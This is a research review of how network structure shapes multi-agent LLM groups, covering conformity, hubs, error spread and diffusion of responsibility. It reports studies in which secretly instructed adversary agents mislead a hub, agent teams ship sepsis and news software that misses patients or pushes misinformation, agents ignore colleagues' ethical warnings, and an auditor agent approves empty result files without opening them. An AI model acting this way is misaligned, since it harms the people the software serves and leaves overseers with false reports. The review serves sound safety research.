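Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. If *β* is 0, agents choose at random. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2, so an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time if *β* is 1 and 82% if *β* is 3.75.

A larger group needs a stronger majority force, *β*, to reach unanimity. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent choosing again picks the minority option with a probability of about e^(−2*β*). The expected number of dissenters in a group of *N* is therefore about *N*e^(−2*β*), which falls below one only if *β* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

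For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that unanimity becomes impractical at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Beyond that size, the expected time to agree grows exponentially and the group can get stuck between two equally good options. A tie-breaking rule or a majority vote would avoid the problem, since neither requires everyone to agree.

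The same tendency can lock a group into a bad choice. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study by the same research group in which a few agents programmed to hold an undesirable view could win over the rest of a population. The others kept the view even after the experimenters removed those agents.

Large groups settled more reliably than small ones in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026). Agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Each gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings. Most runs were simulations using word probabilities taken from the models, after checks showed that this reproduced the behaviour of real agents.

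GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" had no initial preference, but the probability of the group settling on "African" rose with its size:

| Agents | Probability of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early choices can decide the outcome by chance. In a large group, these chance effects average out, but any bias in how agents respond to their recent meetings consistently pushes the group in the same direction. The group can even favour a different option from the one its agents initially preferred. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

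The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A pilot with three agents may therefore be weak evidence of how a group of 100 would behave. The choices in this experiment had no right answer, so the results don't show that larger groups make more factual errors. But they give a reason not to expect extra copies of a model to cancel out a bias they share.

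The two studies reach different conclusions about large groups because their agents had different information and incentives. De Marzo and colleagues' agents saw the whole group and gained nothing by agreeing, while Flint and colleagues' agents saw one partner at a time and earned points for matching.

### Sparse and dense networks of people

Studies of human problem-solving have found advantages for both sparse and dense networks. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated people searching for good solutions and copying from each other. A sparse network, in which people saw only nearby members, found better solutions in the long run than one in which everyone saw everyone. In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16 real people, using eight different networks. Groups did better in networks that spread information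 quickly.

The kind of problem being searched explains part of the disagreement. If every improvement leads towards the same best solution, sharing progress quickly helps everyone reach it. If there are several good solutions and small improvements can't lead from one to another, fast sharing can draw the whole group to the first one it finds. *Mandevillian intelligence* describes an experiment by Mason and colleagues (2008) in which networks that spread information quickly did best on the first kind of problem but lost that advantage on the second.

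How people choose what to copy also matters. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic (2016) reproduced both earlier results in simulations by changing the copying rule. Dense networks did better when members adopted the most common solution they saw, and sparse networks did better when members copied the best one. This is probably because copying the best solution in a dense network can end the search after one round. Following the most common solution is slower, because several members must adopt a good solution before others follow.

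The result also depends on when members start copying. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups had ten rounds to work together on new solutions or copy existing ones. A fully connected group beat a sparse chain if its members collaborated for at least one round before copying. This suggests that an operator of AI agents can delay sharing instead of permanently removing links.

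Real tasks can still favour sparse links. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2020) ran a data-science competition between groups of people, and the groups in networks that spread information more slowly found better solutions in every trial. Evidence from ordinary small teams is less clear. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies of teams of 3 to 15 people, which found a modest benefit from denser ties. It also cites some studies that found an intermediate density best and others that found no relationship.

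Estimating a number differs from finding a solution that one member can demonstrate, because the group is trying to average out its members' errors. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to a network with equal connections, a network with a central member, or no network. Discussion improved the group's estimates when connections were equal and worsened them when one member was central. Centola's later review, *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (2022), identifies centralization as the key network property for this kind of task.

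In the averaging model, an equal network can improve a group's estimate. Suppose the true number is 100 and two people start at 100 and 160, an average of 130. If the accurate person keeps 80% of their own view each round and the other keeps 50%, they converge on about 117. The average improves because the accurate person changes their estimate less. If the less accurate person were the hub of a large star network, their error could spread to everyone.

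Reviewing a software change is closer to estimation than to search, because the reviewers are combining judgements of the same material. Five reviewers have little reason to use a sparse ring once they have submitted sealed answers. In a ring, the reviewer who found the broken login test would reach only two colleagues in the first round. Having every reviewer read all four colleagues instead of two would add only 5,000 tokens per round, based on the earlier figure of 2,500 for each extra colleague that all five read.

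A group of 20 agents reads 190,000 tokens per round if each agent reads all the others, compared with 20,000 if each reads two neighbours, so an operator has more reason to limit links. For an open-ended search, such as finding a faster algorithm, several small teams could work separately for some rounds and then exchange their best results. As with sealed answers, the operator should keep each team's first solution, in case the exchange leads all the teams to the same weaker solution.

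## Choosing whether to route messages through a central agent

A large group can also cut its reading by sending everything through one agent. Suppose 20 agents each write a 500-token report, and one of them, the hub, reads the other 19 and sends back a 500-token summary. The group then reads 19,000 tokens per round, compared with 190,000 if every agent read every other agent's report. But the other agents learn only what the summary contains about each other's reports, and the hub must read 9,500 tokens before it can write the summary.

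### Wheels and circles of people

Research on this choice began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the late 1940s. The psychologist Alex Bavelas proposed describing a group by who could communicate with whom, and asked in a 1950 paper how that pattern affects the group's work. The best-known experiment comes from a doctoral thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), and was published in a journal in 1951. Leavitt divided 100 MIT undergraduates into groups of five and seated each group around a partitioned table, so that members could communicate only by passing written cards through slots.

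Each of the five students in a group held a card showing five of six possible symbols, and only one symbol appeared on all five cards. The group had to identify that symbol, and finished when every member had indicated an answer. Each group solved 15 problems in one of four networks, with five groups per network. In the wheel (a star), four students could write only to the one in the centre. In the Y, the central student had three neighbours, one of whom relayed messages to and from the fifth student. The chain was a row of five, and the circle was a ring. All links ran both ways.

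| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages for a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors over the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job (out of 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

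The wheel was fast and used few messages, but its members enjoyed the work least. The student in the centre usually liked the job, while the four at the edge had little to do but send in their symbols and wait. The evidence on speed is weaker than it looks in the table, because times varied so much within each network that only the groups' fastest solutions differed reliably between networks. Leavitt doubted that the experiment had really tested speed.

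One wheel group accounts for the wheel's high error count over all 15 problems. Its central student seems to have mistaken the other members' symbols for answers and passed them on to everyone. The confusion lasted several problems. In another wheel group, a member suggested a quicker method, reporting the one missing symbol instead of the five on the card, and was ordered not to use it. Circle groups made more errors than the others, but they corrected 61% of them before the problem ended, compared with 37% in the chain.

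### Whether the network matters or the way a group organises

In theory, the circle should have been faster than the wheel. Any network of five people needs at least eight messages, four to collect the information and four to send out the answer. If each person can write only one message at a time, the wheel takes five steps, because the centre has to write four replies. A circle can finish in three steps, using 14 messages, if its members exchange information in the right order.

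By the fourth or fifth problem, the wheel groups had settled into a routine in which edge members sent their symbols to the centre and the centre sent out answers. No circle group found such a routine. Circle members mostly reported that they just sent messages until they got an answer or could work it out, and 17 of their 25 suggestions for improvement were about planning or organisation.

In *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955), Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon argued from this contrast that a network affects performance mainly by making it easier or harder for a group to organise itself. A wheel has one obvious way of working, while a circle has many, and its members can't easily agree on one because they can't all talk to each other. On this view, a circle that found a good routine would perform nearly as well as a wheel.

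The argument matters for AI agents because an operator can give them the routine in advance, specifying what each agent sends, to whom and at which step. A group without a hub then doesn't have to use its first rounds to work this out. This should remove some of the wheel's advantage over other networks, so tidiness alone isn't a sufficient reason to use a hub.

Leavitt's task also suited a hub unusually well, because finding the common symbol only required someone to put five short lists together. In experiments during the 1950s, the psychologist Marvin Shaw found that the wheel's advantage reverses on more complex tasks, such as arithmetic problems whose data are spread among the members. Shaw attributed this to saturation, in which the central person has so many messages to read, answer and relay that the whole group slows down. Similarly, in a pilot study by Crino, White and Porfert in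 *Simulation*, groups making business decisions by telephone did better in a chain than in a wheel.

### Agent groups with and without a hub

The largest comparison among AI agents found similar results. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, researchers at Google and MIT tested up to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks that require many steps and tool use. They tested 260 combinations in all, varying the structure while keeping the prompts, tools and total reasoning tokens the same.

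A single agent served as the baseline. In independent groups, several agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs. In centralised groups, an orchestrator split up the task, checked the results and asked for further rounds. In decentralised groups, every agent debated with every other until they agreed. Hybrid groups had an orchestrator and some direct links between peers.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level error growth |
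|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the tokens in the execution logs, of how much extra work the agents did because of failures in coordination. The 17-fold increase without a hub and the fourfold increase with one do not mean that wrong answers increased by those amounts. A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a group could fail at most 1.9 times as often.

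The third column compares actual failure rates, calculated from the average success rates. By that measure, the centralised and decentralised groups failed at almost the same rate as a single agent. The paper reports this ratio as about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than its averages imply. The trace-level figures also use one fixed value per structure for all six benchmarks, so they can't show on which tasks a hub contains errors best. In the paper's statistical model, trace-level error growth had no significant effect on success once the model included other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.66).

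The aggregator for the independent groups pasted their outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote, so nothing in the design could correct an error. The poor result for these groups therefore also doesn't count against collecting separate answers. The experiment did not test, for example, five reviewers whose sealed verdicts go to a vote.

The breakdown by error type is better evidence of what a hub does. The figures below are rates for each type, and the single-agent range covers different baselines.

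| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out something established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Failure of coordination | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator that reads all the reports together can readily notice when two of them conflict or when one fails to account for a fact in another. It did no better than peer debate at catching numerical errors, which usually can't be found without redoing the calculation. Keeping the orchestrator but adding direct links between the other agents raised coordination failures to 12.4%, so this hybrid was not a safe compromise.

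Whether a central agent helped depended heavily on the task. On financial research, centralised groups solved 63.1% of tasks, compared with 60.9% for decentralised groups and 34.9% for a single agent. One agent could study regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the central agent then combined their findings. On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, centralised groups scored 28.2%, decentralised groups 33.2% and a single agent 56.8%. The central agent created unnecessary subtasks, such as looking up a recipe that any agent could see immediately, and coordination used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

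Financial research resembles Leavitt's symbol problem because its pieces are separate until someone combines them. The planning tasks are closer to Shaw's complex problems, but splitting a fixed token budget among the agents explains their losses better than overloading the hub does.

### A hub that hears a wrong majority

A hub can compare the reports it receives, but it is also exposed to any misleading content in them. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. Five agents each gave an answer with reasons, and a representative agent read all five answers in random order and made the final decision. Between zero and five of the agents giving answers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong one. The questions covered social bias, academic subjects and the choice of software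 tools, and the six models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several smaller open models.

With five honest peers, the representative did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models also withstood one or two adversaries. Accuracy fell sharply once three of the five peers were adversaries, a majority, and kept falling as more were added. Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time when all five peers argued for wrong answers. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost accuracy steadily from the first adversary onwards. Using a reasoning model as the representative did not remove the weakness.

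A simple majority vote among the five peers would also fail with three adversaries if all three chose the same wrong answer. So for most of these models, reading the peers' arguments protected the hub little better than counting their answers would have. The experiment tested only a hub, so it can't show whether a hub is more vulnerable overall than other structures.

Two other results do suggest ways a hub can be worse than a vote. A 7B representative made more mistakes when Ko and colleagues switched three adversaries from Qwen2.5 7B to the more capable 14B version. Adversaries running Qwen2.5 14B also sometimes misled Qwen representatives more than adversaries running GPT-4o did, so a hub may be especially susceptible to arguments from its own model family.

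Longer arguments also reduced accuracy more, even when a single adversary faced four honest peers. On the social-bias questions, lengthening the adversary's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs cut the 7B model's accuracy by 3–4 points. The 14B model lost about 10 points on questions whose text contained enough information to settle the answer, and almost nothing on ambiguous ones. A vote gives a one-line answer the same weight as a three-paragraph one, but a hub that reads free-form reports does not. Software could limit the damage by capping the length of each report.

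Adversaries could also do more damage by changing their style. When three of them claimed expertise or set out a formal-looking argument, the 14B representative's accuracy on academic questions fell further than when they gave plain wrong reasons. These styles did not make the 7B model more likely to give in. The 14B model was the more robust hub in most respects, but it responded more to a well-presented case.

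In all these conditions, the representative saw the question and its peers' opinions at the same time, without first having to commit to an answer. A release manager could instead commit to its own verdict before reading the reports, as the reviewers do.

### How errors travel through a hub

When a hub accepts an error, it passes that error to everyone who relies on its messages. Suppose four other reviewers need to know about the broken login test. If each hears about it over a separate link that independently fails 5% of the time, the chance that all four miss it is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. If they all rely on a single summary that omits it 5% of the time, the chance is one in 20. Each reviewer has the same 5% chance of missing it in both cases, but with the hub they all miss it together, so none of them can correct the others.

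*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors like the spread of an infection. Let β be the rate at which an agent picks up an error from a neighbour, δ the rate at which an agent recovers from one, and ρ(*A*) the largest eigenvalue of *A*, the table of links between agents. Early on, an error spreads if βρ(*A*) > δ. In a star, ρ(*A*) is the square root of the number of agents linked to the central one, so it is 2 with four such agents and 4 with sixteen. In a two-way ring, it stays at 2 however large the ring becomes. Adding agents therefore makes it easier for errors to spread in a star but not in a ring.

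In the experiments behind the model, errors quickly reached nearly the whole group in hub structures and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The model's curves matched both patterns closely, but its rates were fitted separately for each structure. The match therefore shows that the equation can describe the spread after the fact, and is weaker evidence that an operator could predict the spread from the graph.

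### Committed minorities at the hubs

Hubs can also form in networks that nobody designed around a central agent, when some agents have far more contacts than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how these hubs affect a population's conventions. They simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents playing the naming game, the word-matching game from Flint and colleagues' study, but let each agent meet only the agents it was linked to.

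Each choice came from a policy, not a live agent. The policy was a table of word probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted from one of four older models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). Using policies makes huge populations practical to simulate, but it leaves out things live agents can do, such as arguing, noticing that a partner never changes its word, or asking why.

To test how secure a convention was, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word. They then replaced some with committed agents, which always said the other word. The critical share is the smallest committed minority that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On two networks where agents differed in their number of links, the median critical shares were:

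| Network | Committed agents at the hubs | Placed at random | At the least connected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uneven (4 to 100 links) | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly even | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

On the uneven network, an attacker would need about 260 agents at the hubs, 1,600 placed at random or 3,490 at the edges to dislodge a convention. Apart from ties, this order held for every model and pair of words, but the size of the effect varied. The mean critical share at the hubs was 9.0%, well above the median, because some conventions were very hard to dislodge.

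By a rough calculation, the best-connected agents had an advantage because they took part in more meetings. The simulation picked a random link for each meeting, so an agent with ten times as many links took part in ten times as many meetings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents had 55 links on average, compared with 8.6 for the whole population, so they filled about 16% of the places in all meetings (2.5% × 55 ÷ 8.6). A random 16% of agents also filled 16% of the places, as did the least connected 35%, with about four links each. At the median, then, the committed minority needed roughly the same share of places wherever it was in the network, and hubs reached that share with the fewest agents.

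In a star, the hub takes part in every meeting. The experiment did not include a star, but the reasoning suggests that a committed agent at the hub could overturn a convention alone, because the other agents would hear only from the hub. This fits the earlier averaging results, where a stubborn agent had more than twice as much influence at the hub of a five-agent star as on a spoke.

Testing a group as a broadcast can mislead an operator about how well it resists committed agents. When these agents were placed at random, they had to make up 29% of the group to overturn Phi-4's preferred word if everyone could meet everyone, but only 13% if each agent had four links. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 17% to 12%. For Llama, it rose from 24% to 31%, and QwQ-32B showed no clear trend. Because the effect differs between models, an operator can't apply a standard correction.

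Hubs didn't guarantee agreement either. Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any agent could meet any other. They always reached agreement in the two networks without large hubs, but in the very uneven network, which had large hubs, they did so in only 7% of runs with 1,000 agents and in none with 5,000 or more. Agreement in the two networks without large hubs also disappeared when the simulation reshuffled every agent's partners before each meeting. Small, stable groups of neighbours seem to have agreed among themselves first, which an agent could not do with dozens of contacts who disagreed with each other.

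### Memory and agents that bridge groups

How much a well-placed agent remembers can matter as much as which agents it hears from. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each choosing among ten letters and remembering its last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. They compared four "decentralised" networks with four "centralised" ones, in which a few bridging agents joined tight clusters. Every agent had exactly three neighbours, so none of the networks was a star.

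Longer memory had opposite effects on how soon the two kinds of network settled:

| | Memory of 2 meetings | Memory of 10 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised: rounds until stable | 419 | 615 |
| Centralised: rounds until stable | 926 | 190 |

The centralised networks with long memories settled early without reaching overall agreement, because each cluster had fixed on its own letter. In both kinds of network, longer memory left more competing letters at the end. Pairs of neighbours in the centralised networks still matched about 89% of the time, so a reviewer who looked only at neighbouring pairs would have missed the split.

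In all eight networks, agents that bridged clusters matched their partners less often than the other agents did. They received conflicting signals from different clusters, and a longer memory retained more of the old conflicts. A hub that links several teams is in a similar position. It may need a short, current record of what each team has agreed more than a full history of their messages, although this experiment used arbitrary letters and doesn't show what such a hub could safely forget.

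### When to use a hub and which agent it should be

Whether a hub makes reports more accurate depends on how accurate they already are. The earlier formula for a round of discussion applies here, with *a* as the chance that the hub corrects a wrong report and *b* as the chance that it spoils a right one. Suppose the hub corrects half of the wrong reports and spoils 5% of the right ones. If 70% of reports arrive correct, the hub raises that share to 81.5%, but if 95% arrive correct, it lowers the share to 92.75%. A hub that receives reports from strong agents therefore has to be very reliable to avoid reducing their accuracy.

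A central agent, or hub, is most likely to catch errors when the other agents' reports cover different parts of a task and errors show up as gaps or contradictions between them. It is most likely to spread errors when all the agents have judged the same material, when several make the same mistake, or when the others can't see what the hub left out. Simply adding review to the hub's duties doesn't help much. In a test reported in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the manager of eight coding agents reviewed their work, but the team's medical software was still less safe than a single agent's.

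The release reviewers all read the same change, so they have little need for a central model. An ordinary program can collect their sealed verdicts, count them and send every report to everyone. A program has no opinion to favour and can't be persuaded. A central agent is useful if the change is too large for one context and each reviewer has read different files, because it can notice when one reviewer's finding undermines another's.

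Evidence on whether the hub should be the strongest agent is mixed. In Han and colleagues' star, where the hub had to judge a claim, its ability mattered more than that of the agents around it. On web research in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, groups with strong workers did better than groups with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. With Anthropic models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when all the agents were strong, although this mix reduced scores for OpenAI and Google models. The two studies probably differ because the hub in web research relies on workers to find facts it would not otherwise see. The best judge should therefore be the hub when its main job is to judge, but if it mainly collects findings, the best models should do the research.

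A capable agent can still be a poor hub if it won't change its mind. Before giving an agent this position, an operator can have it commit to a wrong verdict, then check that it changes the verdict when shown decisive evidence, such as a failing test. The operator can also check that the agent keeps a correct verdict when shown a confident report that contradicts it without evidence. Choosing a hub from a different model family than its reviewers is also a reasonable precaution, given how persuasive Ko and colleagues' Qwen agents were to each other, though their experiment did not test this defence.

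The hub also needs the strictest protection from attack. Agents that browse the web or open files from strangers are poor choices for the hub, because text planted in those pages or files could turn them into a committed minority of one. If the hub has to summarise, the software can attach the original reports to the summary and let any reviewer object before the decision takes effect. In the release group, the reviewer who found the broken login test could then see that the manager's summary had left it out.

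## Making one agent responsible for the whole result

A hub may slow the growth of errors between agents, but it can compare every report and still not run the finished product. The manager's review of the eight coders' medical software wasn't enough, possibly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because somebody else could deal with it.

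### Bystanders who can't see each other

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss the strains of college life over an intercom. One participant then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. Every voice the student heard was a recording. In the main comparison, the experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

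| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before the victim's speech ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so indifference doesn't explain their inaction. Darley and Latané suggest that the presence of others spreads both the duty to act and the blame for not acting, and that people who can't observe the others may assume somebody has already gone for help. The students couldn't check this assumption because the intercom carried only one voice at a time. Varying the order in which students in the largest groups spoke before the seizure made no noticeable difference to how quickly they reported it.

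Extra bystanders did not make the victim more likely to get help. If *n* people act independently, each with probability *P*, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the rates in the table, this is 85% for one bystander, 86% for two and 84% for five. Help also came later when there were more bystanders. Darley and Latané calculated that the victim had about a 50% chance of getting help within 45 seconds from a lone bystander, and no chance from a group of five. These figures are rough because two of the three conditions had 13 students each.

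An agent that sees only its own subtask is in much the same position as a student on the intercom, because it can't tell whether another agent has already tested the whole system. One difference is that a language model presumably doesn't worry about embarrassment.

### How dividing the work leaves the whole unchecked

Suppose a manager gives each of the five release reviewers a different file. Nobody is assigned to look for a fault that appears only when two files run together, so all five reports may be correct and still miss it. The software that coordinates the agents won't catch it either. As *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) points out, that software confirms that each agent followed the protocol and declared itself finished, which doesn't establish that the output is right.

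*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that built a news recommender this way. One agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation. Another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they had higher misinformation scores. Of the 50 articles the finished system recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a system that a single agent built from the same instructions.

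More links could have helped those two agents, since neither had seen the other's work. But links don't help if agents leave a known problem to others. In the same researchers' consulting teams, some agents emailed colleagues about ethical concerns. The colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the senders, so the group no longer used those links, though they were still on the diagram.

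An agent also has to give something up to check another agent's work. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee of 0.10 to uncover a hazard in a colleague's task, which earns the pair a total of 1. An agent that checks gives up 0.45, the missed reward plus the fee, so checking always benefits the pair but benefits the agent only if its share of the pair's reward exceeds 45%.

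GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below break-even, and always checked when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 checked 98% of the time even when checking left it worse off. The game shows that models differ in how readily they give up some of their own payoff for a check that mainly benefits others. It doesn't show that agents make this calculation at work, because the prompts stated the payoffs, which ordinary teams don't have.

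### A manager and eight coders

Shen and colleagues compared teams with single agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of that gap came from single agents refusing the work, but it was still 2.27 points among proposals that engaged with the request. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' proposals less ethical.

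Srinivasan and colleagues reused the software tasks to find out why. In one, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

No program could meet both goals, so whoever built it had to decide which one to give up. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Even a program that made no mistakes would spend $1,445 per patient to catch 27 cases, and for $1,000 it could catch only 14. Srinivasan and colleagues took a single agent's choice as the standard and asked whether a team of agents running the same model would choose differently.

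The team had a hub-and-spoke structure. A manager read the task, divided it into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders couldn't message each other, but all nine agents could run commands in a shared workspace. The coders could therefore access each other's work there, and any of them could have run the whole program once the modules were in place.

In the other software task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90. Half the articles were misinformation, which tended to attract more views. The safety score for this task is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. For the first task, it is the share of sepsis cases caught, so the sizes of the gaps can't be compared across tasks.

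| Model | Team's sepsis score relative to a single agent (points) | Team's recommender score relative to a single agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from the model's capability or from a good result on a different task.

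Newer models don't reliably close the gap either. Shen and colleagues found that moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 cut the sepsis gap from 15 points to under one, but left the recommender gap at 14. Srinivasan and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 in a differently organised team of agents and found a sepsis gap of 35 points.

### Whether agents tested, noticed and acted

To look for diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. For each run, it recorded whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that the program was missing patients, and whether any tried to fix it, supporting each "yes" with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents, even though a team had nine chances to earn each "yes" and a single agent had one.

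They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is due to an intermediate behaviour. If these behaviours explain the gap, a team and a single agent that behaved alike should get similar scores. Across 1,054 runs, including those that tested remedies, single agents scored 24.1 points above the basic teams. The gap fell to 18.4 points after adjusting for testing, 16.8 after also adjusting for noticing, and 3.9 after also adjusting for attempted fixes, so together the three behaviours account for 84% of it.

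The largest drop came when the analysis added attempted fixes, which suggests that acting on a problem mattered more than discovering it. But the share credited to each behaviour depends on the order in which the analysis adds them. The 84% is also not a causal estimate, because the experimenters randomly assigned the team structures but only observed the behaviours. If the agents in a run were more cautious for some other reason, that run might have both more fixes and a better score.

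On the recommender task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents in the basic team noticed harm in about 7% of recommender runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs, so they seldom had a known problem to ignore. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the recommender result.

### Remedies that spread the duty and remedies that assign it

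Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everyone. They also repeated all three with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One reviewer approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced ranking method.

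On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap, as did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The manager could read files and run commands but had no tools for editing files.

Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the complete system and let that coder change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a safety specification, in which the manager set out the whole system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. Every coder received the specification. The table gives average gains over the basic team across the five models.

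| Set-up | Sepsis gain (points) | Share of sepsis gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing | Recommender gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. A lead makes it more likely that somebody tests the system and repairs it. The specification hardly changed those behaviours, so it probably made each coder's own decisions more cautious. That would explain why using both was the most reliable remedy, even when comparing each set-up's worst runs.

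On the sepsis task, the combination made teams safer than an ordinary single agent and about as safe as one with a prompt that stressed safety. Because the goals conflict, the extra safety also raised treatment costs. On the recommender, the combination still left teams about four points short on average and eight with Opus 4.6. The safety lead alone had no detectable effect there.

A supervisory title does not ensure that an agent checks the result. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system with separate scientist, coder and auditor agents. The auditor counted the folders without opening the files, so it approved an experiment whose results files were empty. A single model given the same material found the error immediately. This account is weak evidence because the system itself wrote the appendix it comes from, but it suggests that an operator should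 check whether the responsible agent examined the result or only looked for signs that one existed.

### How much depends on the topology

These experiments mainly compare a team with a single agent. Going from one agent to nine adds links between agents, but it also changes how the work is divided, the prompts, what each context contains and the amount of computation. The gap between the two therefore doesn't show that hub-and-spoke is a bad topology.

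The group chat is closer to a test of topology because it replaced hub-and-spoke communication with broadcast and kept the task and models the same. On the sepsis task, it recovered 54 of the 59 points that Mythos Preview had lost and 16 of the 36 that Opus 4.7 had lost, but Opus 4.6's score fell by three points. The manager was also told to post who was doing what and to settle disputes, so the gains may not come from the new links alone. Appointing a safety lead required no new links and raised Opus 4.6's score by 38 points.

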